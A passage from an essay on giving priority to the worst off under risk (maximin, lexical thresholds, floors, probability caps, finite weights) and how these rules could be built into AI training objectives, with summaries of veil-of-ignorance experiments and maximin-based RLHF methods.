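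Maximin can also take account of probabilities if we find the lowest welfare level in each state and average these levels, weighted by probability. The safe policy then scores 10 and the risky policy scores 99.999905, so this version of maximin ranks the risky policy higher. It is still extreme in conflicts between people, but Harsanyi's charge of extreme risk aversion fits the lexical threshold rule better than this version of maximin.

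### What absolute priority rules out

The usual way to rank risky policies is by expected social value, which means scoring every possible distribution of welfare and taking the expected score. Adler and colleagues prove that no such ranking satisfies both absolute priority and strong Pareto. Their proof uses the same argument about uncountably many gaps that shows why no scoring function can represent leximin.

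The conflict is clearer in the four-person example if we vary the probability. Strong Pareto requires the outcome with everyone at 100 to score higher than the outcome with everyone at 10. Suppose these score 1 and 0, and the bad outcome, with person 1 at 5, scores minus a billion. The risky policy then has the higher expected score whenever the chance of the bad outcome is below about one in a billion. Lowering the bad outcome's score would reduce the acceptable chance, but never to zero, while absolute priority requires the safe policy at every positive probability.

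The lexical rule keeps part of the standard approach by taking expected values separately below and above the line. The upper-limit rule, which ignores welfare above the line, keeps more of it. This rule minimises expected shortfall, so it ranks all policies by expected social value and remains continuous, but it violates strong Pareto. It also does not answer Harsanyi's objection. It still prefers the safe policy, because a shortfall of 0.000005 is worse than none and gains above the line count for nothing.

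A headcount rule can rank policies by the expected number of people who have enough. This is also an expected social value, but it can favour reckless gambles for people below the threshold. If the threshold is 10 and a person is at 9, the rule ranks a gamble with a 1% chance of 10 and a 99% chance of 0 above keeping that person at 9.

| Ex post rule | Choice in the example | Ranks by expected social value | Continuous | Strong Pareto without risk |
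|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Safe | Separately below and above the line | Separately below and above the line | Yes |
| Upper-limit | Safe | Yes | Yes | Only up to the line |
| Headcount | Safe | Yes | No | No |
| Square-root prioritarian | Risky | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Rejecting what improves everyone's prospects

Conflicts between people don't fully explain this caution. Suppose the four people will be equally well off whatever happens. Under one policy they are all at 10. Under another they are all at 100, except for a one-in-a-million chance that they are all at 9. The second policy gives every person higher expected welfare, but the lexical rule still chooses the first.

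Adler and colleagues prove that every ranking with absolute priority must sometimes reject a policy that raises everyone's expected welfare, even when everyone faces the same risk. If the levels are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, all four people would choose the rejected policy, including the worst off, whom the rule is meant to protect.

Ex post prioritarianism can do this as well. Under the square-root version, 25 points for everyone is better than an even chance of everyone being at 1 or at 64, although the gamble has an expected welfare of 32.5. But the prioritarian accepts the gamble once the chance of ending up at 1 drops below three in seven. A view with absolute priority rejects the gamble however small that chance is.

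Marc Fleurbaey's alternative avoids the conflict. In each state, it finds the equal level of welfare that would be as good as the actual distribution, and then it takes the expected value of those levels. When everyone shares the same fate, this is simply their expected welfare. (The version of maximin that averages the lowest levels works in the same way.)

The drawback, as with Buchak's rule, is that a decision can depend on people it does not affect. Suppose two states are equally likely, and Ann is at 2 in one and 0 in the other. Bob could have the same luck as Ann or the opposite luck. Each person's prospects are the same either way, but with square-root weights Fleurbaey's method scores shared luck at 1 and opposite luck at 0.5. Whether a change in Ann's prospects is an improvement can therefore depend on what happens to Bob, even if the change does not affect him. Adler and colleagues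 want to rule out such influence. They argue, for example, that new archaeological evidence about Cleopatra's health should not affect today's public policy.

### When every policy carries some risk

The safe policy in the example is unrealistic because nothing an AI system does is certain to leave everyone with enough. Medical advice can be wrong, and refusing to give it can also leave a patient worse off. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that, given a person's evidence, almost any claim about the world has some probability of being true.

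This makes worst-case maximin useless if every policy has some tiny chance of leaving somebody at the lowest possible level, because all policies then tie. The lexical rule can still rank the policies by expected shortfall, but those shortfalls will almost never be exactly equal, so welfare above the threshold will almost never affect the ranking. In practice, the rule would behave like the upper-limit version.

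For example, if two policies have expected shortfalls of 0.0000050 and 0.0000051, the lexical rule requires the first, even if the second would make everyone ten times better off. No existing system can estimate the probability of rare accidents that precisely. Errors in the estimates would often determine which policy the system chose, and it would give up large benefits for a reduction in risk that might not exist.

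Under uncertainty, Widerquist's argument holds without his assumption that somebody is always below the threshold. A small chance that someone will fall below the threshold is enough to take up all the resources above it, even if everyone turns out to have enough.

Giving shortfalls priority only when they are certain would avoid this, but the protection would almost never apply, because hardly any shortfall is certain in advance. The more promising repairs are a floor on expected welfare, a cap on the probability of a shortfall, and a finite weight on shortfalls.

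### A floor on expected welfare

With a floor of 10 on each person's expected welfare, the system can choose the risky policy and still refuse to leave someone at 5 for certain. However, the floor protects people's prospects, not how their lives actually go. Suppose the system assigns the four positions in policy A of the earlier example by lot. Everyone's expected welfare is then 35.25, as it was behind the veil, so the policy meets the floor even though someone is certain to end up at 2 and someone else at 9.

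Such a lottery may be fairer than always giving person 1 the worst position, though whoever loses it still does not have enough. Peter Diamond raised a concern about this kind of fairness in 1967, in response to Harsanyi. The ex post rules do not account for it, because the expected shortfall is the same whether the system draws lots or assigns person 1 to the bottom in advance.

A floor on expected welfare is more reasonable when each person faces many small, independent risks, because gains and losses then tend to balance out over her life. It is least reasonable when a single bad outcome could kill or ruin her.

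Judging prospects instead of outcomes can change policy even without a threshold. *Consumption, Risk and Prioritarianism* (Adler and Treich, 2016) studies how much a society should consume now when its future is risky. Under standard assumptions, ex ante prioritarianism, which judges prospects, always recommends more current consumption than utilitarianism does. Ex post prioritarianism, which judges outcomes, usually recommends less. So a designer who asks only for "extra weight for the worse off" has not specified whether the system should leave more or less for a risky future than utilitarianism would.

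### A cap on the probability of shortfall

Another repair is to keep absolute priority but apply it only when the probability of a shortfall exceeds some cap. If the cap is one in 100,000, the system may choose the risky policy, because its probability of a shortfall is one in a million.

Small risks add up, which makes it difficult to cap the chance of leaving somebody below the threshold. Suppose the cap is one in 100,000 and each decision carries an independent one-in-a-million risk. If the cap applies to each decision separately, a system can make a million such decisions and stay within the cap every time, even though the chance that somebody falls below the threshold at least once is about 63%. If the cap applies to all the decisions together, the eleventh decision exceeds it.

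Huemer illustrates this with criminal trials. Suppose it is absolutely wrong to impose more than a certain risk of punishing an innocent person, and courts convict only when the probability of innocence is a thousandth of that limit. After millions of trials, the total risk will still be far above the limit, so the limit would prohibit almost any criminal justice system in a large society. It is also unclear whose decisions to add up. If we count everyone's, the standard of proof has to rise with every trial that other courts hold. If we count only each juror's own decisions, the standard depends on who is on the jury. The designer of an AI system would similarly have to decide whether a limit covers one copy of the system, all its copies, or other companies' systems as well.

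Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, respond by applying the cap to each person separately. They argue that moral constraints protect individuals, not collections of individuals, so risks to two different people need not add up to a forbidden risk to "someone".

This works better for an AI system that makes many small decisions about different people, but it can permit terrible policies. In a case from Huemer, the cap is 10% and a soldier can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or by having a computer randomly choose one of ten cities, each with a million innocent residents, and destroy it. A cap for each person forbids the shooting but allows the destruction of a city, because no resident faces a risk above 10%. A limit on the expected number of victims would block this result, but that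 limit would then provide most of the protection.

Any cap on risk also creates a new line where a tiny increase in risk matters enormously. If the cap is one in 100,000, a sufficiently large benefit can justify a risk just below it, but no benefit can justify one just above it. This is difficult to defend because, if some benefit outweighs a small risk, it seems a larger benefit should be able to outweigh a larger risk (Barrington 2022, *Deontological decision theory*).

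Smith, developing an idea from Chad Lee-Stronach, suggests ignoring very small risks. The decision-maker removes every outcome whose probability is below a cut-off, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and then applies the lexical ranking. In the four-person example, the risky policy would then count as guaranteeing 100 for everyone, so it would tie with a policy that really did. Smith says only that we may ignore such risks, so a cautious decision-maker could still prefer the real guarantee.

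A more serious problem is that the result depends on how we divide up the outcomes. To adapt one of Smith's examples, suppose a pile contains ten million identical-looking pills, most of which cure headaches, and we may ignore any outcome with a chance below two in ten million. If one pill is poisoned, we may ignore the risk and give a friend a pill. If ten are poisoned, the risk of death is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. But if we treat each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each has a chance of only one in ten million, and we may ignore all ten.

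An AI system with a detailed model of the world could dismiss almost any danger by splitting it into enough unlikely scenarios and ignoring each one. Smith's solution is to judge whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be rather than how probable it is. A designer who adopted this solution would have to give the system a measure of abnormality as well as probability estimates.

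### A finite weight on shortfalls

If a shortfall that is certain to happen gives us a reason of weight $W$ to avoid a policy, the simplest approach is to give the same shortfall a weight of $p \times W$ when its probability is $p$. Huemer recommends this to anyone willing to give up lexical priority. A threshold rule would then maximise expected total welfare minus $\lambda$ times the expected shortfall.

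In the example with four people, the risky policy raises expected total welfare by almost 360 points and adds 0.000005 to the expected shortfall. The safe policy is better only if $\lambda$ is above about 72 million. The rule also avoids the problem of adding up decisions, because the penalty for a million similar risks is a million times the penalty for one. The system gets the same answer whether it judges the risks one at a time or together.

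The weighted rule can still reject an option that raises everyone's expected welfare. With $\lambda = 2$, it ranks a certain 10 points for everyone above a gamble with an even chance of putting everyone at 9.9 or 10.2, although the gamble's expected welfare is 10.05. But a large enough gain or a small enough risk will always reverse such a decision.

The rule does not absolutely protect people below the line, but the same weight can strongly protect them from likely shortfalls while allowing a remote risk of one. If $\lambda$ is a million, the system still accepts the risky policy, but it would let one person fall from 10 to 5 for certain only if others gained more than five million points in total. A system that serves a billion people may sometimes have that option, so Crisp's objection to finite weights still applies.

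## What people choose behind a veil of ignorance

Philosophers have argued over whether to give the worst off absolute priority, a guaranteed floor or a finite weight, and researchers have also put the choice to people in small laboratory versions of the veil of ignorance. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) tested two of Rawls's predictions: that people behind the veil would agree unanimously on a principle, and that they would choose the difference principle. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) reports a larger series of these experiments, in which nearly every group agreed on a principle but only one chose to maximise the lowest income.

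### Four principles and a unanimous vote

The participants were students at the universities of Manitoba, Maryland, Florida State and Warsaw, in groups of five. They considered four principles for distributing income:

- maximise the lowest income, which is maximin applied to money
- maximise the average income
- maximise the average after guaranteeing everyone a minimum income, which the group sets
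- maximise the average while keeping the gap between the highest and lowest incomes within a limit, which the group sets

The table shows the sample problem that introduced them to the choice. The class sizes come from *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026), and the averages are calculated using them.

| Income class | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Distribution 3 | Distribution 4 |
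|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (5%) | $32,000 | $28,000 | $31,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium high (10%) | $27,000 | $22,000 | $24,000 | $20,000 |
| Medium (50%) | $24,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium low (25%) | $13,000 | $17,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Low (10%) | $12,000 | $13,000 | $14,000 | $15,000 |
| Average | $20,750 | $19,150 | $19,850 | $18,050 |

In the basic design, each participant worked through four similar problems alone. They picked a principle, drew a slip of paper that assigned them to an income class, and received $1 for every $10,000 of income. The slip also showed what they would have earned under the other principles.

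The group then had to agree on one principle by secret ballot. Its choice determined which distributions the experimenters would use to pay the members, who did not know those distributions in advance. If the group failed to agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random. Participants could propose other principles, and they talked for about 25 minutes on average.

Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, about 78% chose the highest average with a guaranteed floor. Ten groups chose the highest average without a floor, and one chose maximin. Only seven groups failed to reach a required unanimous decision, all in Poland, where the experimenters cut discussion short.

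Many participants wanted to keep people from starving but feared that too much redistribution would discourage work. This fear is a weaker objection to maximin than it seems, because maximin also rules out taxes that leave the poorest with less.

In 74% of the unanimous groups, at least one member personally preferred another principle. Before any discussion, after reading only a short description of the four principles, 57% of participants ranked the floor principle first and 10% ranked maximin first. The experiments had no comparison group that knew its income class before choosing, so they cannot show how much the veil itself affected people's choices.

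### How high a floor?

The popular principle is a family of rules. In the sample problem, a floor of up to $12,000 selects distribution 1, as maximising the average does. A floor above $12,000 and up to $14,000 selects distribution 3, and one above $14,000 and up to $15,000 selects distribution 4, as maximin does. One participant noticed that a very high floor is "kind of like maximizing the floor".

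The average floor at the three North American universities ranged from about $10,300 to $11,300 a year, slightly above the $10,000 poverty level that Frohlich and Oppenheimer assumed. In Poland it was about $19,700. Individual groups chose floors from $2,000 to $24,000.

In the sample problem, the North American average floors would not rule out any distribution, and no distribution would meet the Polish average floor. But a floor near $11,000 could matter a great deal in other cases. In one practice problem, the lowest income was $6,000 in the distribution with the highest average income and $13,000 in the one maximin would select.

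Participants' general attitudes to redistribution, as reported on a questionnaire, explained 44% of the variation in floors. Frohlich and Oppenheimer see the floor as the result of bargaining between people who weigh need, entitlement and incentives differently. Participants behind the veil therefore agreed widely that there should be a floor but much less about where to set it, so the veil does not answer the objection that any particular threshold is arbitrary.

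### Caution without maximin

Frohlich and Oppenheimer treat maximising average income as Harsanyi's principle and conclude that it did only slightly better than Rawls's. This is unfair to Harsanyi, whose principle maximises average utility, not average income.

People who maximise expected utility with the standard function introduced earlier choose distribution 1 if their relative risk aversion $\gamma$ is below about 1.4, distribution 3 if it is between about 1.4 and 8, and distribution 4, maximin's choice, only if it is above about 8. Choosing a floor of $13,000 in this problem is therefore consistent with Harsanyi's theory and fairly ordinary caution. The votes are good evidence that few participants were cautious enough to want maximin, but they don't show whether participants chose a floor because they believed in guaranteed minimums or because they were averse to risk.

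*Rawls Part III* (2003) summarises a study of how much students in India valued raising a society's lowest income. The students compared two alternatives with a society whose lowest income was 3,000 rupees.

| Society | Lowest income | Average income | Highest income | Share preferring it to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,000 | 35,333 | 100,000 | |
| First alternative | 10,000 | 35,333 | 86,000 | 96% |
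| Second alternative | 4,250 | 15,016 | 36,550 | 33% |

Nearly everyone accepted a higher minimum when the average stayed the same. The second alternative raises the lowest income by 1,250 rupees but cuts the average by more than half. Maximin requires choosing it too, but only a third preferred it. Some of that third may have wanted a smaller gap between rich and poor rather than the highest possible minimum.

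In *Social Position and Distributive Justice*, Swope, Cadigan and colleagues tested Rawls's idea with a game in which one person decides how to divide money, and reported less risk-averse preferences behind the veil. Other experiments found more concern for the worst off. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) cite work by Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch in which people behind the veil gave the worst off more priority when the decision affected others as well as themselves. Fear of ending up at the bottom cannot explain that difference, because the chooser runs the same risk of ending up there in both cases.

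### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, asked people to choose a principle for an AI system. They recruited 2,508 people online for five studies and excluded those who failed a comprehension test, which left 2,101. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four. The other three members were bots, but participants in four of the studies believed the bots were people. Some fields had many more trees than others, and an AI assistant could add to the harvests.

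Participants instructed the assistant either to collect trees for the most disadvantaged players or to collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players in the richer fields. In the veil condition, participants chose before learning which field they had, while the control group already knew. Participants expected a bonus that grew with their harvest.

In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 9.3 times as high behind the veil, but the estimate was imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 37.6). In the two largest studies, the odds were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high. Most participants behind the veil chose to help the disadvantaged.

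The researchers then gave people new positions and asked which principle they would choose for another round. In the second study, among participants who had benefited from choosing to help the disadvantaged and now had a rich field, 66% of the veil group and 30% of the control group kept their principle. Among those who had gained from choosing maximisation and now had a poor field, only 29% of the veil group and 33% of the control group kept theirs. The additional round was hypothetical, however, so participants lost nothing by keeping their principle.

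Participants behind the veil mentioned fairness more often than others when explaining their choices. In the first study, mentioning fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and at most 2.5% for political views. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that fairness drives these choices more than risk aversion does.

This comparison probably exaggerates the role of fairness. Participants gave their reasons after choosing and seeing the results, and "it was fair" nearly restates the decision to help the disadvantaged, whereas answers to a general questionnaire about risk do not. In the fourth study, the veil made participants more likely to help the disadvantaged positions even though they knew the others were bots. Since nobody needs to be fair to a bot, self-protection seems a natural explanation. But even in that study,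 mentions of fairness predicted choices better than attitudes to risk did.

### Two options cannot separate maximin from a threshold

Many rules besides maximin favour helping the disadvantaged, so the experiment does not show that people want an AI system to follow maximin. Suppose the assistant's options lead to the harvests below. The numbers are invented, and participants had no equivalent of the third option.

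| Option | Four harvests | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Help the disadvantaged | 6, 8, 14, 20 | 48 |
| Maximise the harvest | 2, 6, 24, 32 | 64 |
| Guarantee a floor of 5, then maximise | 5, 8, 20, 28 | 61 |

If only the first two options are available, maximin, leximin, a floor of 5 and any shortfall rule with a threshold of 10 all select the first. When the third option is added, maximin still selects the first, but someone who only wants everyone to have at least 5 switches to the third.

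Weidinger and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Frohlich and Oppenheimer, because people who most want a guaranteed minimum may choose to help the worst off when the only alternative is maximisation. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing principles that combine a guaranteed minimum with maximisation.

Deck and colleagues did offer a floor when they reran the earlier experiment in 2026, but their participants were AI agents based on language models. In the main version, 29 of 33 groups chose the floor and none chose maximin. In the human groups they used for comparison, 23 of 34 chose the floor and one chose maximin.

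The agents' choices depended heavily on the model and the language. Maximin was the choice of 14 of the 33 groups that used Chinese models and 4 of the 33 that used American ones. With instructions in Spanish, 15 of 34 groups failed to agree, compared with 4 of 34 in English. The agents had no real money at stake, and their models may have learned about the original experiment in training. A developer who used such agents to find out what the public wants could get a different answer by changing the model.

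### Small stakes and leading words

Rawls's argument for caution applies to choices that could leave a person in an intolerable position for life. In these experiments, an unlucky participant went home with less money. That people prefer a higher average income when a few dollars are at stake is weak evidence about what they would accept if they might end up destitute.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer tried to make the stakes feel larger. In some sessions they lowered the worst practice payoffs and raised the best, and in others they credited each participant with $40 and presented the results as losses. Neither change had a significant effect on the floors groups chose. But with only three to seven groups per condition, these comparisons could easily have missed an effect. No affordable experiment could reproduce the stakes Rawls had in mind, either.

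Money is also an imperfect measure of welfare. A guaranteed income of $11,000 may be enough for a healthy student but far too little for someone who needs constant care. The experiments gave everyone in an income class the same amount regardless of need, so they provide little evidence about how people would judge Harsanyi's hospital cases.

Wording could affect the results too. *Choosing Justice* described maximin as a rule under which nobody's income could rise unless the poorest gained as well. Leximin, which has no such restriction, was not among the listed options. Some participants may have rejected maximin because it ruled out gains that leximin would have allowed.

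Frohlich and Oppenheimer also ran sessions without any mention of justice, in case participants were trying to please the experimenters. Floors averaged about $12,400 in these sessions and $12,100 in comparable ordinary ones, with four groups in each condition. The similar averages are mildly reassuring, but wording seems to have mattered more in the AI experiment. When Weidinger and colleagues replaced the descriptions with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and kept the charts of the harvests, they found no significant effect of the veil on people's choices. They suggest that people need words to reason about moral principles. The word "disadvantaged" could also have encouraged people to help. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

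It is also unclear how widely the results apply. Frohlich and Oppenheimer studied students, and Weidinger and colleagues recruited people living in the United Kingdom. Weidinger's team calls its study a proof of concept in Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI*. It told PsyPost that results could differ for other uses of AI and in other cultures (*DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance*, 2023).

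### Does agreement make a principle right?

Frohlich and Oppenheimer think their results help show what is fair. They argue that the experiment made people reason impartially. Their evidence is that students with very different backgrounds chose the same principle, and that background did not predict which principle a group chose. If fairness is what impartial people would agree to, widespread agreement on a floor is evidence that it is fair.

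But impartial people can reason badly. If most groups had chosen maximin, Harsanyi could have said they were too afraid of risk, just as he said of Rawls. A supporter of leximin can say that the groups that rejected maximin gave too little weight to the person who would end up at the bottom. Counting votes does not settle either dispute. Weidinger and colleagues accept that experiments cannot conclusively decide which principles should govern AI, and Neuman (2026) makes the same point about language models in *Justice After Identity*, arguing that a principle does not become just by being common in what people write.

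The experiments are more directly relevant to Rawls's argument about the strains of commitment, which depends partly on what people can accept once they know their place in society. The 66% who kept their principle after moving to a rich field provide some evidence that people can still support the worst off after learning their own place. A stronger test would require people to live with the principle for longer and give up something they valued to keep it.

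## Building the rules into an AI objective

A floor constraint rules out every option that leaves anyone below a stated level. A second method, such as maximizing total welfare or bargaining between the people who control the system, then chooses among the remaining options. If maximin or leximin is the whole objective, there is almost nothing left for a second method to decide.

In the five-policy example, a floor of 5 leaves policies B, C and D. If the system then maximises the sum, it picks B. If persons 3 and 4 own the system and bargain over it, they also settle on B, because both fare better there than under C or D. Leximin picks D whatever the owners want. Under maximin, C and D tie, so only the choice between those two is left open.

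*Position* (2026) recommends a similar division for AI alignment in general. It proposes a floor of properties that a system must never violate, with room for people's differing values only above that floor. It acknowledges that this overrides many preferences people have. But a system could respect all these properties and still choose policy A, unless they include a minimum level of welfare for each person.

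### The highest floor everyone can have

Maximin is the strictest floor that a system can meet. Write $u_i(x)$ for person $i$'s welfare level under option $x$. An option gives everyone a floor of $f$ if $u_i(x) \ge f$ for every person, which is the same as requiring the lowest of those levels to be at least $f$. Some option achieves this exactly when

$$f \le \max_x \min_i u_i(x)$$

The right-hand side is the lowest level under the option that maximin selects, so the highest floor that everyone can have is the maximin value, which is 7 in the example.

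| Floor | Policies that pass | Highest sum among them |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | All five | 141 (A) |
| Above 1, up to 2 | A, B, C, D | 141 (A) |
| Above 2, up to 6 | B, C, D | 70 (B) |
| Above 6, up to 7 | C, D | 43 (C and D) |
| Above 7 | None | |

Raising the floor from 5 to 7 gives person 1 one more point and lowers the total from 70 to 43. A designer with such a table can decide whether that is worth it, while maximin always selects the highest floor that any policy can meet.

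A fixed floor also stays the same when the options change. If a sixth policy gave everyone 8, maximin and leximin would switch to it, although its total is only 32. A system with a floor of 5 would still choose B.

Designers who want a floor that is always possible to meet could set it at, say, 80% of the maximin value, which is 5.6 in the example and again leads to B. But percentages make sense only if the zero point of the welfare scale isn't arbitrary. If we add 100 to everyone's level under every policy, 80% of the maximin value is 85.6, and all five policies meet the floor.

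A floor of 10 rules out every policy, so the system needs a fallback. Minimising the plain shortfall from 10 gives B. Maximising the number of people who reach 10 gives E. Lowering the floor until some policy passes is equivalent to maximin, and gives C and D. If a designer sets a floor that the system can rarely meet, the fallback will determine most of the system's choices.

### Training on the lowest group reward

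Developers have already used maximin to train language models. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with people choosing between pairs of answers. Developers fit a reward model that predicts these choices, then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, replaced the single reward model with one for each group of people. Their objective is

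$$\max_\pi \ \Big[\min_{g} \ \mathbb{E}\big[r_g(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big]$$

where $\pi$ is the language model, $r_g(x,y)$ is group $g$'s reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and the last term penalises the model for drifting too far from its starting point. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the model in that group's favour.

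The algorithm does not need group labels in advance. It assigns each person to the reward model that best explains their choices, refits the models to their new members, and repeats. The designer still has to fix the number of groups. If the designer allows for two and the population contains a small third group, the algorithm will merge it into one of the others.

The first test used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. Of the simulated users, 80% wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while the maximin version produced positive, short ones. The result shows that maximin can stop a majority's preference from overriding a minority's, but it is weak evidence about real conflicts, since a review can be both positive and short.

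The second test used Tulu2-7B, a larger model, with GPT-4 in place of human annotators. A single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70% accuracy when the two groups were the same size, but its accuracy for that group fell to 42%, worse than guessing, when the first group was ten times as large. Chakraborty and colleagues then measured how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, favoured the trained model's answers over the original model's.

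| Dataset | Maximin: first group, second group | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, first group ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| Second | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
| Third | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

Maximin did 10 to 15 points better for the second group than a single reward model trained on the lopsided data. But Chakraborty and colleagues seem to have trained the maximin model on evenly split data, so the middle column is the fairer comparison, and it shows an advantage of 2 to 8 points. With only 50 test prompts, each percentage has a standard error of about 7 points, so no single difference is strong evidence, although all of them favor maximin.

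*Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, which first circulated in 2024, studies the same problem mathematically. In its opening example, half the population values three answers at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 1/2 and 1. If a developer pools everyone's choices, the answers look equally good, and the system may pick one that leaves half the population with nothing. If the developer keeps the groups separate, both maximin and the Nash rule, which multiplies the groups' rewards, select the second answer, which both groups value at 1/2.

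The method estimates a reward function for each group and then evaluates every policy by the least favourable rewards consistent with the data. For the utilitarian, Nash and "egalitarian" objectives, the paper proves the same bound on how far the chosen policy can fall short of the best one. The egalitarian objective is the plain minimum, without leximin's tie-breaking, so a policy can score no higher even if it brings large gains to every group except the worst off.

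### When the worst-off group is small

A maximin system most needs accurate information about the worst-off group, which often has the least data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, showed how much this matters by shrinking the minority's share of the training data. In a version of the film-review task, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority cared mostly about positive ones. In a school mathematics task, the majority wanted brief answers and the minority wanted step-by-step explanations in the style of a Socratic tutor.

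The proposed alternative keeps the maximin objective but changes how the system learns the rewards. It uses everyone's choices to learn which features of an answer people care about, and uses each group's own choices only to learn how much weight that group gives each feature. The table gives the minority's average score under both methods.

| Minority's share | Reviews: MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews: shared features | Mathematics: MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics: shared features |
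|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | | | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A maximin system that knew the true rewards scored 0.808 on the reviews, and both methods scored well below that even when the minority's share was 20%. Sharing features helped most when the minority was very small. On the mathematics task, MaxMin-RLHF did better once the minority reached 15%, probably because the minority then had enough data of its own and gained little from features learned mainly from other people.

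Mukherjee and colleagues also calculate how much data is enough to find the worst-off group. Their bound grows with the inverse fourth power of the gap between that group and the group most similar to it, so halving a small gap can require sixteen times as much data. But if two groups are almost equally badly off, confusing them does little harm to the lowest level, so a developer who cares only about that level does not need to tell them apart.

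Giving the worst-off group all the weight can also slow down learning. In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) trained three small models, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, to match survey answers from different countries and from different demographic groups in the United States. They compared averaging the groups' rewards, using only the lowest reward, and giving more weight to groups with lower running scores. If two groups' running scores are 0.6 and 0.8, for example, the third method gives the first group about 88% of the weight. This method raised the worst-off group's score by up to 28% compared with averaging, and in most configurations it kept overall scores higher than using only the lowest reward did.

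Srewa and colleagues explain that training on the minimum discards what the model could have learned from every other group's feedback at that step, and that learning may stall once the worst-off group improves. Even a designer who accepts maximin as a moral principle therefore has a practical reason to prefer finite weights.

Developers also have to decide whether to take the minimum before or after averaging over answers. MaxMin-RLHF averages each group's reward over many answers and then finds the lowest average, while Srewa and colleagues combine the groups' rewards separately for each answer. Suppose one answer gives two groups rewards of 1 and 0, another gives them 0 and 1, and a compromise gives each of them 0.4. Taking the minimum for each answer favours the compromise, whereas taking the minimum of the averages favours alternating between the first two answers, which gives each group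 an average of 0.5.

### What the scores measure

These systems all score how well a model's answers satisfy a group's preferences or match its opinions, and none of them measures welfare. A model can predict a poor country's survey answers perfectly without making anyone there better off, and people sometimes prefer answers that flatter or mislead them. The scores are also averages for groups. A group averaging 7 can include somebody at 1, and neither a floor of 5 for each group nor maximin across groups would detect that person.

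A further problem is specific to maximin. Most RLHF methods assume that the probability of someone choosing answer $y_1$ over $y_2$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

This depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If we add 5 to all of one group's rewards, we predict the same choices, so no amount of choice data can show which set of rewards is right. But the addition can change which group counts as worst off, just as adding 100 to person 1's levels in the five-policy example changed maximin's choice but not the sum's.

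D'Aspremont and Gevers showed that when we can compare people's gains but not their levels, only the utilitarian sum meets their requirements. Choices between answers provide, at best, information about gains, and even comparing those gains requires assuming that all groups choose equally consistently. A developer who applies maximin to such data therefore has to add a judgement about levels that the data can't supply. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* adds the same constant to every group's rewards and acknowledges that a different constant can change which policy comes out best. This happens with the Nash rule. Changing a shared constant doesn't change which policy has the highest sum or the highest minimum, but the decision to use the same constant for every group does affect who counts as worst off. Floors also require a judgement about levels, because someone has to decide what a floor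 of 5 stands for.

### Guaranteeing each group a minimum

Training methods that guarantee every group a stated minimum seem to be rare. The closest recent example, *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026), is about collecting data. In it, a developer can afford human labels for only some comparisons and uses an AI simulator's guesses for the rest. Each person's "utility" is how accurately the resulting labels represent their preferences, and each group has a minimum average utility that the developer wants to reach.

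They prove that maximising average accuracy can leave a group far below its minimum even when the budget could meet every group's minimum. For any level between 0 and 1, there is a two-group case in which the first group's minimum is 1 and the budget could meet both minimums, but maximising the average leaves the first group at that level. They also prove that whenever the budget can meet all the minimums, some set of group weights leads to an allocation that does. This works in their setting because labelling has diminishing returns. The developer can label a group's most informative comparisons first, so each further label adds no more than the one before.

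Weights can imitate a floor in the five-policy example too. If person 1's welfare counts between 18.75 and 28 times as much as anyone else's, the weighted sum selects B, as a floor of 5 does. With a smaller weight it selects A, and with a larger one C and D. But weights cannot always imitate a floor outside settings like the one Ding and colleagues study. Suppose two people can have welfare levels of (10, 0), (0, 10) or (4, 4). A floor of 4 selects (4, 4), but no weights do. If the weights add up to 1, one person has a weight of at least a half, so giving that person 10 produces a weighted sum of at least 5, while (4, 4) always produces 4.

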